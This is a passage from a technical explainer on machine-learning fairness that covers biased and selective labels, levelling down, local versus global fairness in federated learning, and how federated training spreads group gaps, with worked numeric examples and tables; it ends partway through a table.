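All these studies treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a fairness constraint can make predictions match the true outcomes more often, even as they match the records less often. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives conditions under which this happens.

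Suppose an employer wants to predict who will do well in a job. Group A has 3,000 people and group B has 1,000. Half of the people in each group have strong applications. In both groups, 80% of people with strong applications would do well, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. The most accurate rule is to select everyone with a strong application and no one else, which is right 80% of the time.

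Suppose managers recorded half of group B's good performers as poor performers. Of the 500 people in group B with strong applications, 400 did well, but the records show only 200 successes and 300 failures. A model trained on these records will therefore select nobody from group B.

Equal opportunity prevents this. The managers' mistakes affected good performers with strong and weak applications equally, so 80% of the recorded successes in group B still have strong applications, the same share as in group A. The best rule therefore satisfies the constraint even on the biased records. Under this constraint, a rule that selects nobody from group B must also select nobody from group A, which would cause far more recorded mistakes.

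| Rule chosen from the records | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: select strong applicants from group A only | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity: select strong applicants from both groups | 76.25% | 80% |

An employer who checked only the records would conclude that fairness costs 2.5 points of accuracy, when it actually adds 7.5.

Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule selects the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each, with its mistakes falling at random. The true base rates must therefore be equal. They also assume that only group B's records are biased and that there is enough data to ignore sampling error. Let *r* be group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule, and ν the share of group B's positives that the records show as negative. Equal opportunity then leads to the best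 rule if:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, *r* is 0.25, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left side is 0.40. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds however many of group B's positives are mislabelled, as long as some are recorded correctly.

The constraint can lower true accuracy if group B is larger and the outcome is harder to predict. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 60% of those with strong applications and 40% of those with weak ones would do well. Managers again mislabel half of group B's good performers. The left side is now −0.1. Without a constraint, the model selects strong applicants from group A and nobody from group B, and its true accuracy is 55%. With equal opportunity, selecting nobody produces the fewest mistakes as measured against the managers'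 labels, so true accuracy falls to 50%. Group B is no better off, and the bias in its records now keeps group A's strong applicants from being selected.

The choice of metric also matters. In the original example, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, because many of group B's recorded failures were really successes. Equalized odds would therefore rule it out. Demographic parity can also rule out the best rule if some of group B's positives are missing from the data. If half of each group is truly positive but half of group B's positives are missing, a perfect rule selects half of group A and only a third of the people recorded in group B.

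Giving more weight to group B's recorded successes sometimes works too. In the original example, counting each of them three times makes the base rates equal and leads to the best rule. But this fails if different kinds of bias cancel out in the base rate. Suppose group B has 200 actual positives and 600 actual negatives. If 400 of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are mislabelled as negative, the records contain 100 positives and 300 negatives. The base rate is still 25%, so there seems to be nothing to correct.

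In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) extend the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'. They also prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model, and derive the conditions under which demographic parity leads to the best rule.

The assumption of equal base rates is the hardest to defend. In the employer's records, 50% of group A and 25% of group B did well. If those records were correct, the same constraint would lower true accuracy by 2.5 points instead of raising it by 7.5. The employer can't tell from the records alone whether they are correct, so it would need other evidence, such as a new assessment of a random sample of employees by people who don't know which group each employee belongs to.

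### When outcomes are known only for people who were selected

Sometimes labels are missing because of the decision itself, which is called the selective labels problem. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. Among these borrowers, the lender's decisions are 90% accurate in both groups. Everyone with a known outcome was approved, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups and equal opportunity seems to hold.

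These figures leave out the people the lender refused. The true positive rates really are 100% if none of those people would have repaid, but only 57% in group A and 28% in group B if all of them would have. Accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94% in group A and from 27% to 97% in group B. Only the 30-point gap in approval rates is certain, because it doesn't depend on repayment.

One solution is to use borrowers to stand in for similar applicants the lender refused. If applicants of a certain kind had a 25% chance of approval, each borrower of that kind counts as four people. This assumes that people with the same recorded features would repay equally often whether or not the lender approved them, so the result is misleading if loan officers relied on something the data don't include, such as an impression from an interview. The method also doesn't work for applicants who had no chance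 of approval, since no borrowers resemble them.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that some conclusions are possible without this assumption. They measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by the selection gap. They can prove that some decision rules are not on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. For such a rule, they construct another that is more accurate for both groups and whose selection gap is no larger. This could help a regulator determine whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Whether other rules are on the frontier depends on the missing outcomes.

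A lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of these loans but learn how often such applicants repay. Courts have less freedom to experiment like this.

### When a gap closes because one group is served worse

Even when labels are complete and correct, average accuracy doesn't show how a method closed the gap between groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise fairness methods for levelling down, or achieving equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the others. They are concerned with losses that don't help the worse-served group.

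Their main example is cancer screening, where a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. To illustrate with invented figures, a model screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 100 people in each group have cancer. It finds 90 of the men's cancers but only 70 of the women's, with 500 false alarms in each group. The hospital could equalise the true positive rates by raising the men's cut-off or lowering the women's.

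| Rule | Cancers found, men | Cancers found, women | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | 1,000 | 94.8% |
| Raise the men's cut-off | 70 | 70 | 800 | 95.7% |
| Lower the women's cut-off | 90 | 90 | 1,400 | 92.9% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

Raising the men's cut-off closes the gap and increases accuracy, so it would look like a complete success in a study that reported only these two results. But it misses 20 more cancers in men and finds no additional cancers in women. Lowering the women's cut-off finds 20 more cancers but reduces measured accuracy by 1.9 points.

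Accuracy is misleading here because 99% of the people screened do not have cancer, so it depends mostly on the number of false alarms. The most accurate rule in the table is to flag nobody, which also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

A hospital can avoid this by deciding how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Lowering the women's cut-off finds 20 more cancers but causes 400 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than 20 times as bad. Raising the men's cut-off avoids 200 false alarms but misses 20 cancers, so it makes sense only if a missed cancer is less than 10 times as bad. Plain accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

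Some researchers instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of people without cancer whom the model leaves unflagged. It is 87% for the original model, 83% after raising the men's cut-off, 91% after lowering the women's and 50% for flagging nobody. This ranking is more sensible, but balanced accuracy also implies a particular weighting of errors. At a base rate of 1%, a missed cancer counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

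Levelling down is common because most fairness metrics require equal rates without setting how high they should be. Methods that preserve as much accuracy as possible usually move both groups' cut-offs, as in the earlier two-group example, which lowers the rate in the better-served group and raises it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran standard examples from both Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two popular fairness toolkits. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

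*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found instead that on tabular data, one group usually gained as the other lost. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 25% to 63%. Such gains and losses can partly cancel out in overall accuracy, so it may drop only slightly even when results for each group change a lot.

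Some losses are unavoidable. The programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied had limited places, so helping one group more meant helping another less. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses that are necessary to improve another group's situation. They also describe cases where levelling down can be a useful form of pressure. In one case, officials in Benton County, Oregon, supported same-sex couples' claim to marry by suspending all marriage licences until the courts had ruled on the state's marriage law. That was a deliberate and temporary step towards extending a right, but fairness methods usually level down without anyone deciding that they should.

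### Requiring a minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality constraints with minimum rate constraints. A hospital could require the model to find at least 85% of cancers in each group. Raising the men's cut-off would then not help meet the requirement, because the women's rate would still be 70%. A related approach is to maximise the rate of the worst-served group, and lowering the other group's rate would not help with that either.

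In their test on the Adult dataset, ordinary demographic parity raised the share of women predicted to have a high income and lowered the share of men. A minimum selection rate could raise the women's rate to match the men's without lowering the latter, but this reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as under ordinary parity and left the men's rate unchanged. It was more accurate than ordinary parity but did not close the whole gap. These results come from the data used to set the cut-offs, so they may be somewhat better than the results for new people.

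A minimum rate doesn't fully prevent levelling down. In the screening example, a model that maximised plain accuracy under an 85% minimum would raise the women's rate to 85%, but it could also lower the men's from 90% to 85%, because the model is more accurate when it flags fewer people. The hospital could prevent this by setting the men's minimum at their current 90%.

The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because the hospital could otherwise meet it by flagging everyone. Lowering the women's cut-off increases the number of people who need follow-up from 1,160 to 1,580. If the hospital can't examine that many, it has to find more capacity, accept a lower minimum or give some of the men's follow-up places to women.

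## Fairness across the whole population and fairness at each client

Global and local fairness can differ even when every hospital in a network correctly calculates its gaps between groups, often because members of different groups go to different hospitals.

### Why local and global gaps differ

Suppose two hospitals share a model, and each has 500 patients from group A and 500 from group B. At hospital 1, 200 patients in group A and 50 in group B are truly positive. At hospital 2, 50 patients in group A and 200 in group B are truly positive. In both groups, the model finds 90% of truly positive patients at hospital 1 and 60% at hospital 2.

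| Truly positive patients found | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Hospital 2 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both hospitals | 210 of 250 (84%) | 165 of 250 (66%) |

Each hospital satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but the network as a whole has a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap arises because 80% of group A's truly positive patients are at the hospital where the model works well, compared with 20% of group B's.

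A group's global rate is a weighted average of its rates at the clients, and each group has its own weights. Let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the shares of group A's and group B's truly positive people who are at client *k*, and let *t*ₖ and *u*ₖ be the two groups' true positive rates there. Then:

global gap = Σ *a*ₖ*t*ₖ − Σ *b*ₖ*u*ₖ = Σ *a*ₖ(*t*ₖ − *u*ₖ) + Σ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)*u*ₖ

The sum with *t*ₖ − *u*ₖ is an average of the local gaps. The sum with *a*ₖ − *b*ₖ comes from differences in how the groups are spread across clients, and it can be large even if every local gap is zero. In the example, this second sum is the whole 18-point gap, which is the 0.6 difference in weights times the 30-point difference between the hospitals' rates.

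The weights depend on the metric. For selection rates, each client's weight is its share of the group's members. For false positive rates, it is the client's share of the group's truly negative members, and for predictive values, its share of the group's flagged members. Both hospitals in the example have the same mix of groups, so demographic parity at each hospital would guarantee it for the network. The same guarantee doesn't hold for equal opportunity, because the groups' base rates differ between the hospitals.

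Calibration within groups is an exception. If 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the positive outcome in each group at every hospital, the same is true when the hospitals pool their data. The reverse doesn't hold, since a score can be too high at one hospital and too low at another.

Local and global gaps can point in opposite directions. Suppose the model found 95% of group B's truly positive patients at hospital 1 and 65% at hospital 2, 5 points more than for group A at each. Group B's global rate would be 71%, still 13 points below group A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but most departments in the example accepted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments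 with low acceptance rates. According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), the reversal is impossible when both groups have the same weights, which random assignment roughly achieves in a clinical trial.

A fair global rate can also hide local gaps. *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three clients where the true positive rates for men and women are equal overall but unequal at each client. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and a small client's gap has little effect on the global gap. A clinic with 2% of each group's truly positive patients could have a 30-point gap and change the global gap by only 0.6 points.

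The server can calculate the global gap without seeing any client's records. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the clients first establish the total number of truly positive people in each group, here 250 and 250. Each client then divides the number of these people its model found in each group by that group's total, and subtracts one result from the other. Hospital 1 gets 180/250 − 45/250 = 0.54, and hospital 2 gets 30/250 − 120/250 = −0.36. The sum is the global gap of 0.18. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, reveals only this sum to the server. The separate figures would be misleading as measures of local fairness, because neither hospital has a local gap.

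### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, use information theory to separate the unfairness that both levels share from the unfairness that appears at only one. They define global disparity as the mutual information between a person's group *Z* and the prediction *Ŷ*:

I(*Z*;*Ŷ*) = Σ P(*z*,*ŷ*) log₂ [P(*z*,*ŷ*) / (P(*z*)P(*ŷ*))]

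The mutual information between a model's decision and a person's group is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the decision reduces uncertainty about the group. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. With two groups of equal size, it is 1 bit if the decision always reveals the group, and about 0.03 bits if the model selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

Local disparity, I(*Z*;*Ŷ*|*S*), where *S* is the client, is the mutual information between *Z* and *Ŷ* at each client, averaged with more weight on larger clients. It is zero only if demographic parity holds at every client. Both this measure and the population-wide one can be adapted to equalized odds by also conditioning on the true outcome.

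Hamman and Dutta split the two disparities as follows:

I(*Z*;*Ŷ*) = unique + redundant

I(*Z*;*Ŷ*|*S*) = unique + masked

Unique disparity is the information about the group that the prediction provides and the client doesn't. It equals the lowest local disparity that can be reached by moving predictions between clients while preserving both the relationship between prediction and group and the relationship between client and group. Subtracting it from the global disparity leaves the redundant disparity, and subtracting it from the local disparity leaves the masked disparity, neither of which can be negative.

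Their examples involve two banks of equal size that lend to men and women. In the example of unique disparity, each bank has equal numbers of men and women, and the model approves every man and refuses every woman, so the global and local disparities are both 1 bit.

In the example of redundant disparity, 90% of one bank's customers are women and 90% of the other's are men. The model approves everyone at the mostly male bank and nobody at the mostly female one. Each bank treats its men and women identically, so the local disparity is zero. Across both banks, however, 90% of men and 10% of women get a loan, which is a global disparity of 0.53 bits. Someone who already knows which bank a customer uses learns nothing more about the customer's sex from the loan decision.

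In the example of masked disparity, both banks again have equal numbers of men and women, but one approves all the men and none of the women, while the other does the reverse. Half of all men and half of all women get a loan, so the global disparity is zero, while the local disparity is 1 bit. A customer's sex can be determined from the bank and the decision together, but neither gives any information about it alone.

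The hospital example is a case of redundant disparity. Among truly positive patients, the global disparity is 0.03 bits and the local disparity is zero.

Real models usually mix these types, which makes the split harder to interpret. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women at both of the banks with the 90/10 customer mix. Local and global fairness fail in the same way, with a 20-point gap in favour of men at each bank and overall. Yet the unique disparity is zero, because a customer's bank predicts their sex better than the decision does. The global disparity of 0.03 bits counts as redundant and the local disparity of 0.01 bits as masked. The local and global gaps can therefore have the same cause even when the unique disparity is zero.

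Measuring in bits can also make discrimination against a small local minority look minor. In the same example, a 20-point gap comes to about a third as many bits at a bank where one sex makes up 10% of customers as at a bank with an even mix. It therefore makes sense to report each client's gap in percentage points too.

### When fairness at one level guarantees the other

Hamman and Dutta's theorems follow almost directly from the two equations:

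1. If redundant disparity is above zero, global disparity is above zero even when local disparity is zero.
2. If masked disparity is above zero, the model is locally unfair even when it is globally fair.
3. When local disparity falls to zero, global disparity also falls to zero if and only if redundant disparity is zero. It is enough that every client has the same mix of groups.
4. Local disparity is always below global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. It is enough that, once the decision is known, the client provides no further information about the group.

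The last theorem is too strong as stated. Without masked disparity, local disparity can't exceed global disparity, but the two can be equal. Local disparity can also be lower than global disparity when masked disparity is present, as long as redundant disparity is larger than masked disparity. This happens in one of Hamman and Dutta's experiments.

The models in these experiments were trained with FedAvg on the Adult dataset, which was split between two clients in different ways. Sex was the sensitive attribute. The results are in bits.

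| Division of the data | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of women at both clients | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly women at one client, mostly men at the other | 0.0431 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, the rest at the other | 0.0317 | 0.1761 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |

In the second row, masked disparity is above zero, but local disparity is far below global disparity, so checking only the clients would reveal almost no problem. In the third row, checking only the overall population would miss most of the problem.

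These divisions are artificial, especially the third. But even a modest difference between clients in the share of women considerably changes the split between redundant and unique disparity. Women made up a third of the data overall. When they made up 40% of one client's data, redundant disparity rose from zero to 0.0133 bits and unique disparity fell from 0.0340 to 0.0186 bits. Global disparity and accuracy hardly changed.

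Averaging over clients also hides some of the unfairness. In a milder version of the third division, the local disparity was 0.0536 bits, which is the average of 0.1056 bits at one client and 0.0017 bits at the other.

The redundant part depends on the trained model, but a federation can know before training that it will be at most I(*Z*;*S*), the information that a person's client gives about their group. This is zero when all clients have the same mix of groups and 0.53 bits for the banks with the 90/10 split. Institutions can calculate it from counts of each group at each client to find out whether local demographic parity could leave a large global gap.

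If the mixes differ, requiring demographic parity at both levels forces two clients to select the same share of people. When each client selects its groups at equal rates, the global gap is the difference in weights multiplied by the difference between the clients' selection rates, so it is zero only if those rates are equal. In the New York federation, a model shared by just Brooklyn and Mount Sinai West would have to flag equal shares of their patients, although 24% died at one and 6% at the other. With more than two clients, selection rates can differ as long as the differences cancel out in the global gap.

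Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy at both levels because a client can raise its true positive rate without ignoring its base rate. If hospital 2 found 90% of truly positive patients in both groups, as hospital 1 does, both gaps would be zero. Here, making the model work equally well at every client also makes it fair to the groups.

### The best accuracy under both constraints

Hamman and Dutta also work out how much accuracy a federation must give up to satisfy both levels. They call this calculation the Accuracy and Global-Local Fairness Optimality Problem. The data fix how many people there are with each combination of group, client and true outcome. The unknowns are the shares of people to select from each combination, which makes eight shares for two groups and two clients. The goal is to:

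minimise P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y*) subject to I(*Z*;*Ŷ*) ≤ ε₉ and I(*Z*;*Ŷ*|*S*) ≤ εₗ

Here *Y* is the true outcome, and ε₉ and εₗ are the permitted global and local disparities. The error rate is a linear function of the shares, and both disparities are convex functions of them, so this is a convex program. Any mixture of two permitted solutions is therefore also permitted, and a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The clients need to provide only counts.

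On synthetic data, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness depended on the type of disparity. With unique disparity, tightening either the global or the local limit reduced accuracy. With redundant disparity, accuracy depended mainly on the global limit, and with masked disparity, mainly on the local one. When the groups were split 90/10 between clients, no model with zero global and local disparity could be more than 64% accurate. Hamman and Dutta divided the Adult data in a way that produced mostly masked disparity and a noticeable amount of redundant disparity, and the trade-offs there were more mixed.

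The basic program doesn't include the features, so it allows a perfect predictor, which selects exactly the people who are truly positive. Without fairness limits, the best accuracy is always 100%, however hard the outcome is to predict. The program therefore measures only the losses forced by the labels and by the mix of people at each client, and leaves out those caused by noisy features.

To address this, Hamman and Dutta restrict the program to decisions that can be derived from a trained model, as Hardt and colleagues did for a single population. For each group, they plot the model's true positive rate against its false positive rate, then add the points for selecting nobody, selecting everybody and reversing all the model's decisions. The program may use only points in the area between these four, all of which the federation can reach by randomly changing some decisions. Hamman and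 Dutta used this version for the Adult data.

An invented example shows the difference. One bank has 900 women and 100 men as applicants, and 30% of each group would repay a loan. The other has 100 women and 900 men, and 50% of each group would repay. The trained model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. The table gives the best possible accuracy when demographic parity must hold exactly.

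| Requirement | Perfect predictor allowed | Decisions derived from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| Local parity | 100% | 80% |
| Global parity | 92% | 77.8% |
| Both | 90% | 76.4% |

Requiring local parity does not reduce accuracy, because the most accurate decisions already satisfy it. Meeting both requirements lowers the perfect predictor's accuracy by 10 points but the trained model's by only 3.6, because the trained model's approval rates differ less between the banks.

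The most accurate way to reach global parity with the trained model would leave one bank approving no men. The model approves 48.8% of men and 39.2% of women, so the banks could close the gap by refusing 96 of the men it approves. Refusing men at the mostly female bank causes the fewest additional mistakes, because only 63% of the approved men there would repay, compared with 80% at the other bank. The 96 refusals would therefore include all 38 men approved at the mostly female bank. That bank would still approve 38% of its women, but the two banks together would pass a check for global parity.

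The restricted program covers only what can be achieved with one model's yes-or-no decisions. A better model could improve on this, and so could the same model's scores, which distinguish between people who receive the same decision. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the solution to the true positive rates that the best possible scores allow for each group at each client, so the calculation accounts for noise in the data. In practice, its method and several others can enforce fairness both across the whole population and at each client.

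### Which level to enforce

Researchers disagree about whether global or local fairness should come first. Ezzeldin and colleagues call global fairness the end goal. *LoGoFair* (2025) calls local fairness indispensable because people use the models locally, and *pFedFair* (2025) makes it the main aim for the same reason. *FedFACT* (2025) adds that individual hospitals may have legal requirements to meet. Duan and colleagues think a hospital network needs both, since it has to be fair across everyone it serves and within each hospital.

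A person judged by one client has a more obvious reason to complain about a gap at that client than about a gap across the whole population. If a woman's hospital misses more cancers in women than in men, she gains nothing from another hospital that misses more in men. Meerza and colleagues consider local fairness more important when, for example, hospitals train a shared model to detect brain tumours, because the model affects diagnoses at each hospital.

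But local fairness can also leave people with good reason to complain. In the two-hospital example, a truly positive patient from group B has a 66% chance of being detected, compared with 84% for one from group A. Patients in group B may not be reassured that their usual hospital has the same low detection rate for both groups, especially if they live near it because of past segregation.

Enforcing only local parity amounts to treating the client as an acceptable explanation for differences between groups. Legal scholars have proposed similar conditional metrics, which compare groups only among people who share some relevant characteristic. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) notes that legal or subject experts have to choose this characteristic. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) argues that the mathematics can't justify the choice, and that the characteristic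 may reflect past unfairness. One could argue that Berkeley applicants chose their departments, but that argument is much weaker for patients who go to the nearest emergency department.

The network operator has the strongest reason to look at global fairness, because no client can see the global gap from its own data. Both hospitals in the example could truthfully report that they treat the groups equally. The operator also has more ways to respond. It can improve the model for hospital 2, whereas asking both hospitals to favour group B would create local gaps. For example, if group A's rates stayed the same, finding 100% of group B's truly positive patients at hospital 1 and 80% at hospital 2 would close the global gap but create local gaps of 10 and 20 points.

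Even so, the operator should check fairness at each client before choosing a model. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, trained 400 models on each of two census datasets, with the data divided among 20 simulated clients. They examined 50 models per dataset whose overall accuracy was within 0.8 points of a baseline model's on one dataset and 0.4 points on the other. The selection gap between men and women varied considerably across clients and often differed from the global gap. On the Dutch census data, the fairest of these models for a client was usually nearly as accurate as the most accurate one, but for one client it was the least accurate. An operator who picks a model by overall accuracy therefore also decides, perhaps unknowingly, which clients get a fair one.

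Some clients, such as the X-ray site with only five Black patients, are too small for a local fairness requirement to be meaningful. The global gap is easier to estimate. For these small clients, an operator may have to combine data from several similar sites or several years.

For regulators, whether to compare people within each site or across all sites depends on who is responsible for the decisions. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) reviews European case law and finds no fixed rule for whom to compare. In the *Allonby* case, the European Court of Justice held that this depends on the reach of the contested rule. A "single source" must be responsible for the inequality and able to restore equal treatment. This suggests that a court would compare patients within a hospital if each hospital sets its own cut-off, but might compare patients across the network if the network sets one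 cut-off for all. The cases the paper reviews do not settle this for systems that many organisations share. The paper raises similar doubts about multinational companies, where a court could compare everyone a job advertisement might reach, everyone who applied or only the qualified applicants.

American courts have also hesitated to rely on an overall gap when local managers make the decisions. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let women from across the country sue Walmart as a single class. SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* explains that the class had to show common questions of law or fact. Daily Kos' *Betty Dukes and her fellow plaintiffs* quotes the Court's view that an overall disparity produced by managers' discretion "does not suffice". The ruling didn't decide whether Walmart had discriminated. Unlike Walmart's 3,400 stores, the clients in a federation may all use the same model.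 That could give plaintiffs the common question that the women at Walmart lacked, although a client that adjusts the model for itself would weaken the argument.

If a regulator checked only local fairness, companies could also avoid the rule easily. Suppose the two banks in the example of redundant disparity were branches of one company. As a single client, the company would fail demographic parity by 80 points. If it registered the branches as separate clients, it would pass at both without changing any decisions.

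## What federated training does to group gaps without mitigation

A client that joins a federation replaces its own model with a shared one. The shared model is usually more accurate because it is trained on more data, but the gap between the client's groups can grow or shrink, even without mitigation.

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, measured both effects with US census data. Their 51 clients were the 50 states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 people's records for training and 2,000 for testing. Small neural networks predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, who was employed and who had public health insurance. They also divided 200,000 celebrity photographs among clients at random and predicted whether the person in each was young.

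### Standalone, centralized and federated models

Chang and Shokri compared standalone models, each trained on one client's data, with a centralized model trained on all clients' pooled data and a federated model trained with FedAvg, which doesn't pool data. They tested every model on each client's own test data, so the table shows local gaps, averaged over clients and five runs. Each cell gives the standalone, centralized and federated results in that order.

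| Task and groups | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.167 / 0.203 / 0.217 | 0.146 / 0.177 / 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.321 / 0.307 / 0.322 | 0.506 / 0.478 / 0.514 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.019 / 0.015 / 0.013 | 0.042 / 0.034 / 0.029 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.108 / 0.079 / 0.072 | 0.226 / 0.170 / 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.054 / 0.040 / 0.038 | 0.092 / 0.059 / 0.059 |
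| Employment, race | 0.287 / 0.240 / 0.241 | 0.374 / 0.243 / 0.237 |
| Age in photographs, sex | 0.226 / 0.223 / 0.238 | 0.219 / 0.222 / 0.264 |

Federated training produced more accurate models than standalone training on every task. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5% for income, from 68.3% to 70.9% for health insurance, from 75.9% to 82.3% for employment and from 81.2% to 86.3% for the photographs.

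The gaps grew or shrank depending on the task. For income, both gaps between men and women grew by about 5 percentage points. For health insurance and employment, every gap shrank, and the equalized odds gap between racial groups in employment fell by almost 14 points.

The racial gaps are harder to interpret. Chang and Shokri compared nine racial groups and took the largest difference between any two, so a state with only a few test records for some group could have a large gap by chance. For income, the change in the racial gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

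### How much of the change comes from federation

A client can compare the federated model with its own standalone model to see whether joining would help its population. Testing whether federated averaging itself widens the gap between groups requires comparing the federated model with the centralized one, because both use the same data.

Chang and Shokri conclude from this comparison that the federated algorithm itself introduces bias, but their results only partly support this. For income and sex, centralized training widened the demographic parity gap by 0.036 and FedAvg widened it by 0.050, so federation could have added at most 0.014. For equalized odds, the corresponding difference is 0.021, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.030 between centralized runs. The photographs are better evidence, since centralized training left the equalized odds gap almost unchanged and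 FedAvg widened it by 0.045. For health insurance and employment, the federated gaps were about the same as the centralized ones or slightly smaller.

Some of the increase in the demographic parity gap for income may come from better predictions. For example, if two groups have the same error rates but base rates 20 points apart, raising the difference between the true and false positive rates from 40 to 55 points widens the gap from 8 to 11 points. But this can't explain why the equalized odds gap also grew.

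Differences between clients' data may also affect the gaps. The states' shares of each group varied more in the income data than in the health insurance and employment data, where the gaps shrank. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes from experiments with several models and datasets that federated learning is highly vulnerable to unfairness when clients' data differ. But Chang and Shokri divided the photographs at random, so a gap can grow even without large differences between clients.

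A single training run would be weak evidence for any of this. In their work on equally accurate federated models, Heilmann and colleagues point out that choices such as the random seed, batch size and number of local passes through the data can produce models with similar accuracy but different fairness. Chang and Shokri reduce this problem, at least for random seeds, by using five runs, across which the federated demographic parity gap for income and sex had a standard deviation of only 0.005.

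### Which clients gain and which lose

Clients varied widely around the averages. For income and sex, accuracy rose by similar amounts in almost every state. The gap widened in most states, though by very different amounts, and narrowed in some.

Chang and Shokri measure a client's bias by the gap of its standalone model. The more biased a client was, the more its gap tended to shrink when it joined the federation. Clients with small gaps tended to end up with larger ones.

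This correlation doesn't prove that the biased clients harmed the others. Suppose the shared model has a gap of 0.20 at every client. The gap then falls by 0.10 for a client whose own model had a gap of 0.30 and rises by 0.15 for one that started at 0.05, whatever caused the shared model's gap. Chance also strengthens the correlation, because some models trained on only 1,000 records will have unusually large or small gaps that a different model would not reproduce.

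Chang and Shokri therefore also measured how each client's updates affected the others. In every round, they recalculated the average without client *i* and checked how this changed the gap at client *j*:

influence of *i* on *j* = Σ (gap at *j* without *i*'s update − gap at *j* with it)

The sum runs over all training rounds, and a positive value means client *i* made the model fairer for client *j*. More biased clients mostly made the model less fair for others, while less biased clients mostly made it fairer. These effects built up steadily during training.

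This is better evidence that bias spreads. It doesn't show how fair the final model would have been if a biased client had never joined, because each calculation leaves out only one update and the client's earlier updates remain in the model.

The gaps before and after averaging fit the same explanation. The gap shrank when the least biased client trained the shared model on its own data, then widened again when that model was averaged with the other clients' models. At the most biased client, local training widened the gap and averaging narrowed it.

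Clients with small gaps therefore have the most reason to compare the shared model with their own before they use it. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) note in *Benefits of the Federation?* that a client may lose interest in a federation that doesn't improve its own results, though some clients have to take part for political or economic reasons. If the clients with the fairest models left, the federation would lose the updates that reduce other clients' gaps. Training separate models for clusters of similar clients might avoid some of these conflicts, since Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) found in *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning through Personalization* that such methods can improve local fairness.

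### How bias can spread through a few parameters

In their census experiments, Chang and Shokri used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to see how much sex affected the model's income predictions. At the most biased client, sex pushed predictions up for men and down for women, while the other features contributed about equally for both, so the gap came mainly from the model's direct use of sex.

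The federated model relied on sex less than this client's standalone model did, but more than the centralized model did. This reliance decreased during centralized training but barely changed after the first 100 rounds of federated training.

Chang and Shokri traced this to the weights connecting the sex feature to the network's first layer, which made up 104 of 1,792 parameters, or about 6%. Local training made these weights larger relative to the rest of the layer at the most biased client and smaller at the least biased client. The server then averaged the clients' parameters, so every client began the next round with part of the increase.

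To test whether these weights controlled the gap, Chang and Shokri multiplied them by different factors after training.

| Weights for sex multiplied by | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
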